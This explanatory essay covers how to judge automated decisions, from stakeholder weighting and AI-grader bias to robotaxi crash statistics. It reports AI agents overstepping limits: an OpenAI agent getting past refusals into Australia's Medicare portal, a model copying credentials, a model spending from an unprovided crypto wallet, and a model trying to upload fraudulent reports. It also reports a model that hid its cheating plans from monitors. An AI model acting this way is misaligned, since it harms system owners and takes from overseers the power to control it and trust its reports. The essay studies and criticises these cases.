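### Scoring a drive by the reasons of everyone affected

A vote counts every judge's opinion equally, including those of people with nothing at stake. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the people a decision affects. Its example is a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where solid lines forbid overtaking. The policymaker wants the car to obey the rule, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car following for long.

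The method gives each option a score between 0 and 1 for each person at every moment, averages those scores over the drive, and combines them:

S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃).

F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the averages for the policymaker, driver and cyclist, and the weights w add up to 1. B is a balance factor that shrinks when the weights are unequal and reaches zero if any weight is zero.

Suryana and colleagues simulated four options: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. More weight on the cyclist favoured the large gap, and more weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind.

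The closest pass won even though the cyclist's comfort counted for a third of the score, possibly because comfort was averaged over the whole drive. In the published formula, passing one metre closer than the cyclist's safety threshold lowers that moment's score only to about 0.82. If the pass takes 2 seconds of a 20-second drive and the other moments score 1, the cyclist's average is still 0.98. That is probably higher than a cyclist would rate the experience after such a close pass. Requiring a minimum gap, however much time a closer pass would save, would fix this.

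The balance factor is the same for all four options under any given set of weights, so it can't change which one scores highest unless it reduces every score to zero. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't settle what the weights should be. Still, the method could help to map a permissible set. There is a case for including an option that scores highest under some reasonable weights, but not one that scores far below the best under all of them.

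### Grading work with many good answers

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, raise the same problem when they work on their own. There are many acceptable ways to write a business plan or repair a program. Evaluators often use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, which lets different answers earn full marks.

Software tests can check whether code works, which seems to make code easier to grade, but tests can be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI points out that tests from real projects can fail valid solutions because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. Tests can also pass code that a project's *maintainers*, who decide what goes into it, would reject. Maintainers turn down plenty of working code because it is confusing or changes too much.

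*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 maintainers to turn their own standards into a test for AI models. A solution that fails any of the criteria marked as "blockers" scores zero. The other criteria, such as readability, only raise or lower the score. If a good solution would fail a test over a superficial detail, such as a function's name, a language model adapts the test.

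Each rubric's author also tries to break it. They write a deliberately bad solution, and if it passes, the rubric is too loose. They also write a good solution that differs from the standard one, and if that fails, the rubric is too rigid. Driving assessors could use this practical method to check the boundary of a permissible set.

The boundary still depends on the maintainer. One task requires a single function that prints every warning in a program. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output is correct today, but part of the warning could go to the wrong place if someone later changed the function. This is a blocker under the rubric. Another maintainer might have merged the change and asked for a cleanup later. Lu and colleagues accept that designing rubrics is "inherently subjective".

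Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It gives more weight to thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. The share of its changes that a maintainer would merge could be higher, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose marks for quality.

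In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and reviewers often found subtle problems in the accepted versions. Maintainers sometimes merge flawed code, so even an expert's approval is imperfect evidence that a change is correct.

### How well AI graders match experts

Expert grading is slow. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average for each comparison of finished work. Evaluators therefore increasingly use *AI graders*, language models that mark the output of other models. The GDPval grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with one another, which was only 71% of the time.

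Breaking a judgment into small yes-or-no questions seems to help. In *RubricsTree* (2026), which concerns AI health advice, an automated grader using such questions agreed with a panel of six experts at a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for a grader working from general principles. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) reports a similar pattern in physics exams, where AI and human markers agreed more about clearly defined skills than about criteria that needed interpretation.

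Some of this improvement may come from moving the disagreement to an earlier stage, when somebody decides which questions to ask. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for the same business problems. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. In one case, the experts' scores for the same answer ranged from 0% to 100%. An AI grader that followed any one of those rubrics perfectly would still have contradicted some of the experts.

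AI graders also have biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a way to detect one of them: show a grader two identical answers and see whether it prefers the one shown first. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order in which a rubric lists the scores can also affect the mark, and proposes averaging over different orders.

Self-preference is harder to remove. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade their own work and each other's on tasks where a program could check every criterion. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures on coding problems as those of unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts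 were correct overall. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

A model that misinterpreted a problem when writing the code may make the same mistake when grading it, so the bias needn't be favouritism. Majority votes by five graders from different model families reduced the bias, but some of it remained.

### When the judges agree and are wrong

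Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, and a judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence that it is right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small AI graders whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly related to human ratings. Repeating a test can reveal random noise but not a consistent mistake.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on shared mistakes. It compares three language models with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and no written reasoning. All five marked the same essays, conversations and other texts, which people had already judged. Seven of the nine datasets used graded scales, and on all seven the AI graders agreed with one another more than with the humans. On one set of chatbot replies, average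 agreement was 0.66 between AI graders and 0.31 between the AI graders and the human labels, measured by a version of kappa that penalises larger differences more.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took 84 wrong answers that one of the decision models, Jev, had given with especially high confidence. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on those items, and 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about half would have. Pooling the graders' verdicts never clearly improved on the best single grader. An evaluator who saw four systems from different companies agree on one of these items would have been very confident in an answer that the human labels marked wrong.

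The human labels may not always be the right standard. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The AI graders may have chosen a defensible minority answer in some of those cases. The raters may also have followed conventions that the AI graders were never shown. But neither explanation covers all the shared errors, because some were on items where the human raters were unanimous.

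How much the objection matters depends on what the judges are deciding. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether a child was visible, they can check evidence outside their own opinions, much as a later test can sometimes settle a disputed diagnosis. But no measurement can settle how much delay is worth accepting. For that kind of question, agreement among people who know the facts and have heard each other's reasons is about as good a basis as anyone can get, provided that the panel includes the people at risk.

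A panel watching clips of the approach on 24th Street could therefore include crossing guards and parents as well as experienced drivers. If some clips showed a child for only a moment, the organisers could ask each member what they saw before asking what speed they would accept. If a member missed the child and approved a high speed, the organisers could then treat that verdict as a mistake.

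## Right results reached for wrong reasons or without permission

A panel that watches clips of cars passing a school can judge each car's speed, but not the reason for it. Suppose the whole panel approves of a driverless taxi that passes the queue on 24th Street at 10 mph, but the taxi slowed down only because its software mistook a red poster for a traffic light. The decision was faulty even though the speed was acceptable, because the next taxi will go faster once somebody removes the poster.

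A good result can also hide a lack of permission. An office assistant might work out correctly where a file is and fetch it, but use a colleague's keys without permission. An assessor has to check reasons and permission separately, because better reasoning about the file wouldn't give the assistant permission to use the keys, and permission to drive on 24th Street doesn't correct the taxi's mistake about the poster.

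### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

The best-known case of an unsound reason comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

One of the systems produced readable rules, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

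Suppose, to use invented figures, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that those with asthma die 5% of the time if treated in intensive care but 20% of the time if sent home. A model trained on the records of a hospital that puts asthma patients in intensive care will correctly learn that 5% of them die. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to admit, it will send asthma patients home because their predicted risk is below average, and 200 of every 1,000 will die instead of 50.

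The usual test would not reveal this. Engineers hold back some records during training and score the model on them afterwards. But the asthma patients in those records also went to intensive care, so a model that rates asthma as low risk gets a better score.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which don't produce readable rules. On one set of patients, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor. The team still chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see and change the number attached to asthma. The team also knew how to remove the asthma problem from the neural networks, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. For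 instance, if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

Choosing a readable model doesn't always reduce accuracy. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients that shows the effect of each feature as a graph, and it scored slightly higher than the less readable methods they compared it with. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, and the researchers suspect that early or intensive treatment explains those patterns as well. A doctor can delete or redraw any of the graphs.

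The model doesn't need this repair for every use. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a 2022 talk, Caruana called the original a good model for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they now get, and for that purpose the low figure for asthma is right. A hospital using the model to decide who gets that care needs to know what would happen to patients who don't get it.

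### Changing one detail at a time

A tester who can't read a model's rules can change one feature of a case and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model gives a patient without asthma a 10% risk of death, which is odds of 1 to 9. The tester changes the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" and leaves everything else alone. If the model is a logistic regression with a weight of −0.4 on asthma, the odds become

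(1/9) × e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.074,

which is a risk of about 6.9%. A doctor who saw the risk fall would know that something was wrong.

The same method can reveal a *shortcut*, a pattern that coincided with the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it. Repainting the Suburban or removing a poster in a simulated version of 24th Street shouldn't change the taxi's speed, but adding children to the pavement should make it slow down.

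The tester has to think of the right feature to change, and may not think of pregnancy. Deleting a feature is not enough, because other features may carry the same information. Wheezing was among the 46 features in the pneumonia data, so a model trained without the asthma feature could still pick up part of the pattern. Some changes also produce a patient or a street that could not exist, and the model's answer then means little.

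Even so, this would be a good way to investigate the Santa Monica crash. Waymo could replay the taxi's recorded approach, changing the school, the queue and the time of day one at a time. If the software set the speed at 17 mph in every version, none of those details had affected the speed on its own. If it set the speed at 25 mph without the school, Waymo could show that the taxi had slowed down for the school, though perhaps not by enough.

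### What an agent may do without asking

Questions of permission come up most often with *software agents*, programs that use language models to carry out tasks by searching the web, running code and operating other software. An agent's *scope of authorisation* is the set of actions that someone with the authority to approve them has allowed it to take, for a particular purpose and under particular conditions.

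*Explicit permission* is permission someone has stated, such as an instruction to search the web for figures on medicine spending. *Implied permission* covers steps that the task plainly needs and nobody concerned would object to, such as opening a public page or trying again when it fails to load. *Overreach* is any action that neither kind of permission covers.

Most disputes are about implied permission, because nobody has written it down. It helps to imagine whether the user would have agreed if the system had asked first. In one case, a user asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job lost access to its files, the model searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user would presumably have let it restart the job, but many people would refuse if an assistant asked to copy their credentials to another machine.

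The user's agreement isn't always enough, because people can only pass on permission they have. A manager can't authorise an employee to read a competitor's files, however useful the files would be. When an agent acts on somebody else's computer, the owner of that computer has to allow it too.

Permission can also lapse when conditions change. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) points out that a decision that was acceptable when a phone network's controller made it may stop being acceptable as the network changes. It adds that predicting an action's effects in a simulated copy of the network does not settle whether the controller should be allowed to take that action. An agent could therefore predict every consequence correctly and still act without permission.

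### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. After repeated blocks, the model tried other ways to get the information and obtained both public and non-public files.

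Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. On the Medicare server, it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or deleted anything.

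The research task was legitimate, and implied permission covered reading the statistics that the portal published. It didn't cover accessing the non-public files or writing to the server. OpenAI's researchers could not have authorised those steps, because the server belonged to the Australian government.

OpenAI has described the fault in two ways. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the company's models accessed government websites in ways they were "not authorised to". A week later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that they had done so in ways they were "not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The first description is more accurate, because agents constantly do things nobody directed them to do, and most of those things are fine.

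The Australian government judged the outcome and the access separately. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", since the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. He still called the breach utterly unacceptable. The two judgments are consistent because the amount of harm doesn't determine whether the agent had permission.

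In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says the recommendations include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually punish a company for not taking proper steps to stop wrongdoing on its behalf. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the wrongdoing, which would matter here because OpenAI says the access was unintentional.

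### Is persistence an excuse?

The Medicare breach was one of many. In September OpenAI began publishing reports on *misalignment*, under a scheme set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By mid-October it had disclosed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini explains misalignment as failing to follow instructions, or taking actions that the developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. The last condition allows for implied permission, since an unrequested step that the developer would have welcomed doesn't count as misalignment.

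| Task | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Answer a research question | Downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it |
| Complete a test | Paid with cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not provided |
| Look up public data | Accessed and changed live internal systems |
| Grade an evaluation | Tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings |

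The description of the first model in the table as "highly persistent" suggests an excuse. People want persistent agents, because an agent that gave up at the first broken link would be useless. On this view, the model was only trying to finish its task and took a good quality too far. This has some practical value, because engineers would need to fix an agent that oversteps while doing research differently from one that sets out to steal data.

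Persistence explains why the agent kept going, but an assessor needs to know whether it was allowed to. That depends partly on what blocked it. Retrying a page that failed to load does no harm, but a site's refusal to grant access is evidence that the owner doesn't want the agent there. Albanese said that the agent in the Medicare case "didn't accept no for an answer", and hard work would not excuse a human researcher who did the same.

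An agent that ignores a refusal has a better excuse when the refusal is ambiguous. Websites sometimes turn automated visitors away only to limit traffic, and an agent could mistake that for a technical fault. But in two of OpenAI's cases, the model had already noted the problem in its written reasoning. During the hospital download, it wrote several times about whether the actions were "ethical", then went ahead. In the cryptocurrency case, it wrote about whether it had permission to use the wallet, then argued that the details were public and the money was "effectively abandoned". That is a bad argument because unsecured property, such as an unlocked bicycle, still belongs to somebody. The model therefore made the payment for an unsound reason and without permission.

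AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that finishing a task by getting around restrictions, when the user obviously wouldn't want that, is "the most classic alignment failure of all". He also praises OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model while it built new safeguards, and for describing the problem in detail. His criticism seems right, because a restriction that an agent obeys only while the task is easy provides very little protection.

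Training may have encouraged this kind of persistence. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's scoring programs probably made cheating more likely by rewarding cases they failed to detect. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's answers correct and others incorrect, without consistently flagging how the model had got the data. OpenAI says it has since improved this grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. If Bengio is right, the people who designed the training deserve more of the blame, but the agent still acted without permission.

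### What logs and recorders can prove

Investigators can reconstruct such cases only from records. An agent's *event log* lists its actions and the responses it received, with times. The log can show that a site refused a request for files and that the agent later obtained them. To establish that the agent overreached, an investigator also needs a record of its instructions and access rights at the time.

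A log also helps only once somebody examines it. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of what Information Age describes as billions of recorded runs. The company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, and the agency noticed the message the next day. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes security researcher Ax Sharma, who warns that if a leading laboratory can't see this happening in real time, organisations using agents should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

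Cars have carried simpler records for years. Since July 2024 the European Union has required every new car to have an *event data recorder*, which saves the speed, braking and a few other measurements for about five seconds before a crash. A car going 17 mph covers roughly 125 feet in that time, and the 15-mph zone in Santa Monica ended 40 feet before the crash site, so a record like this from the taxi would show whether it broke the limit in the zone. But an ordinary recorder might have saved nothing, because hitting a child at 6 mph barely changes a car's speed and may not trigger the recorder.

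UN Regulation 157, the rule on automated lane keeping, requires a record of when the system was on, when it prompted the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. This record is good evidence of who was driving, but it doesn't show why the system chose a particular speed.

### How often written reasoning leaves out the real reason

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps can look like an explanation of the answer. The doubts about ethics and permission in OpenAI's cases come from this text. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reveals what actually drove the answer.

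In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning was faithful to how they reached their answers. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. One type of hint presented the answer as the product of unauthorised access to a system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using this hint in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%.

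At rates like these, silence in the text proves very little. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a model did or didn't use a hint, and the reasoning never mentions one. If models that use hints mention them 25% of the time, and the others never do, the odds that the model used it are

1:1 × (0.75 ÷ 1) = 0.75:1,

or about 43%. The investigator began at 50%, so reading a spotless explanation has changed almost nothing. A passage that does mention the hint is much stronger evidence. The same applies to the cryptocurrency case, where the text shows that the question of permission came up, whatever else it may leave out.

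Other tests give more encouraging results. Arcuschin and colleagues, also in 2025, asked models to compare two things, then repeated the question with the two things swapped. If a model says yes both times and gives a plausible argument for each answer, at least one argument must be false. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The test detects only contradictions, so it misses bad reasoning that leads to consistent answers. Google DeepMind researchers found in the same year that models struggled to hide what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Long agent tasks may be hard enough to require this, which would make their logs more revealing than answers to quiz questions.

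All these models are now old, and newer ones may be better or worse. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide their written reasoning. OpenAI saw a version of this in 2025, when it penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing them down. A company that wants to use written reasoning as evidence therefore has to be careful about training models to make that reasoning look good.

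### Should a machine have to give reasons?

One objection to asking for reasons is that no human driver could meet the same demand. Changing Lanes calls this an unfair asymmetry. After a crash, people judge a professional driver by what seems plausible and by the norms of the job, without expecting a record of the driver's thoughts. An automated car would have to show that it recognised and responded to every relevant cue, only because investigators can look inside it.

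Changing Lanes replies that investigators excuse human drivers from this scrutiny only because they cannot inspect a driver's mind after a crash. It argues that they would do so if they could, and that they would be right to.

People's explanations of their own choices are often wrong. In a 1977 experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. Unlike a shopper's choice, a program's decision can be rerun with one thing changed to check what influenced it, provided the company has kept a recording of the inputs and the exact version of the program. This is a better reason to expect more of machines than their ability to write explanations, which may be no more reliable than the shoppers'.

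Changing Lanes would have decisions inspected only after an incident, so that companies don't have to justify every one in advance. That is reasonable for a taxi's choice of speed on an ordinary street. Inspection after an incident would have been too late for the pneumonia patients. The project protected them by finding the asthma rule before any hospital acted on it.

Britain's draft principles for automated cars cover only behaviour and leave out explainability. There is a good case for this, since requiring explanations might reward ones that are merely plausible. But the taxi that slowed down for a poster would pass a behavioural test in any scene that included the poster. Examiners could catch many such faults, without asking for an explanation, by rerunning each scene with a few details changed.

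## What accident rates can and cannot show

Rerunning a scene with a few details changed tests one decision at a time. A fleet makes millions of such decisions, and most people mainly want to know how often somebody gets hurt. The accident rate is the most direct measure of how well the policy behind those decisions does on this. People who disagree about the right speed for 24th Street can still count injuries in the same way. But serious accidents are rare, so measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving.

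### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet passes a school n times without hitting anyone. If every pass carries the same small probability p of a collision, and the passes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find out how high p could plausibly be, statisticians usually look for the value that would make this chance only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

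p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. Ten thousand passes without a collision therefore put the collision rate below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower, but the record can't show that.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, did this calculation for road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show that it was no worse, a fleet would have to drive

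3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers need about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the US rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Injury rates take much less driving to assess because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

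### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a much stricter target. The usual limit for failures that could destroy an airliner is one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure to show that an airliner meets this limit, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can measure failure rates as low as once in a billion hours by testing. They also rejected the popular workaround of having several teams write the same program separately. If three versions each failed independently once in 1,000 hours, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But separate teams may make mistakes on the same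 difficult inputs, and proving that their programs fail independently would also take an impossible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose all you know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing. If you started with no particular view of its failure rate, the chance that it will run for another s hours is roughly

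t ÷ (t + s).

When s equals t, this is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give only an even chance of a thousand more. Littlewood and Strigini thought other evidence, such as experience with similar products and mathematical proof, could add confidence, but not enough to justify a figure like one in a billion.

All these calculations assume that every trial tests the same system. Companies keep updating the software in automated cars, and a new release may contain a fault that the old one didn't have. Strictly speaking, the count of miles without an accident should then restart at zero. An engineer who counts the old miles toward the new release is assuming that it is at least as safe as the old one, which is what the testing was supposed to establish.

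Cars that share software also don't fail independently. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) warns that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it. A power cut that disables traffic lights could affect hundreds of cars at once. If neither event has happened yet, a long clean record is weak evidence against either.

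### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it doesn't show that Waymo matches the human death rate. Their calculation applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's safety page doesn't report deaths separately. Waymo says it groups them with serious injuries because it hasn't driven far enough to test its death rate alone. The US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used also covers every kind of road, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

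To compare its cars with people, Waymo needs a human crash rate for similar driving. Location matters a great deal. In Waymo's figures, average drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its researchers build the human benchmark in four steps:

- They take police crash records and mileage estimates from the areas where the taxis operate.
- They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
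- They give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most.
- They raise the number of human injury crashes, because drivers don't report about 32% of them to the police.

Crash-rate benchmarks for human drivers can't be matched to the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. The benchmarks also count crashed vehicles, not crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and both cars' miles are included in the human total. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

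*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of this analysis covering the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied the same methods to the longer record. The table includes all crashes, whoever was at fault. The intervals are rough calculations from the numbers of Waymo crashes, made on the assumption that the human benchmark is exact.

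| Type of crash | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

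These are large reductions, and chance can't plausibly explain them. The 95% figure is less certain, though, because it is based on three crashes. Waymo uses police reports to decide which crashes belong in that row and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report, so two missing reports could change the count from three to five.

The totals also combine many software releases. Waymo argues that most of the miles are recent and that splitting the data would make each part less informative. Both points are fair, and almost four-fifths of the miles date from after January 2025. But the combined rate could still hide a problem in the newest release.

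Waymo's fleet has averaged about 12.6 million miles a month since January 2025. Average drivers would have about 2.6 serious crashes over that distance, so a new release as dangerous as average drivers would still have a 7% chance of getting through its first month without one. Injury crashes would give a much clearer warning, since average drivers would have about 48 over the same distance, while Waymo's usual rate would produce about 8.

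### What outside researchers found

Waymo's own researchers produced those figures, so an independent check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Robotaxi companies had to tell the regulator about tiny bumps that most drivers would never report, so the three researchers read the companies' accounts of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

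Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo's rate was probably 60% to 75% lower.

The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81% in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is surprising because the studies used very different human rates, 1.49 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 3.77 in Waymo's. Waymo's human rate is probably higher because it adds unreported crashes and gives extra weight to busy streets, whereas the IIHS researchers averaged over whole urban areas. The IIHS researchers also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo, because they left out those that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported. These differences nearly cancel out overall, but not in every city.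 In San Francisco, the reduction is 76% by the IIHS figures and 90% by Waymo's.

The IIHS study can't settle much about rarer events. Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but average drivers in the same places would have been involved in only about 1.1. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as those drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Its true rate could therefore have been well below the human rate or more than three times as high. Waymo's newer cyclist figures in the table are much more reassuring, although they come from the company.

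About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect for driverless cars from all operators. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and in 66% of the human crashes used for comparison. When the driverless car had people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

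Jang's 42% figure concerns how often a crash injures someone, while Waymo's rates also depend on how often crashes happen, so the figure does not mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage is illusory. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment are down by as much as injury crashes. An empty back seat also cannot explain why the cars injure fewer pedestrians.

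Jang also found a reason to be careful with the companies' accounts of crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact implied that the automated car had struck the other party, but a language model classified only 7 of them that way from the companies' descriptions. Teoh and colleagues used such descriptions to decide which vehicle had struck the other, though a company's wording may influence human readers less than it does a language model.

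Koopman and Widen call another possible problem a *risk subsidy*. Robotaxis are usually new cars with modern safety equipment, while the average car on the road is years older. A fleet could have a lower accident rate than average because of its equipment, even if the software drove worse than a person would in the same car. In Waymo's case, newer equipment seems to explain very little of the difference. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

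These comparisons all use the average driver as the baseline, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average, Waymo's injury rate is still a little over a third of theirs.

None of this evidence applies to other companies' cars. Other operators don't publish comparable mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

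### A lower total with more pedestrian deaths

Even a perfectly measured total of harm does not show who gets hurt. In 2017 a German government ethics commission said that regulators should not license automated driving unless it was expected to cause less harm than human driving, a condition called a *positive risk balance*. Koopman and Widen say the German car industry in particular has used this condition as its guide to acceptable safety. They think it is necessary but not sufficient.

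Suppose an automated fleet replaces every human driver in a city, with these invented results:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 15 | −75% |
| Pedestrians | 40 | 50 | +25% |
| Total | 100 | 65 | −35% |

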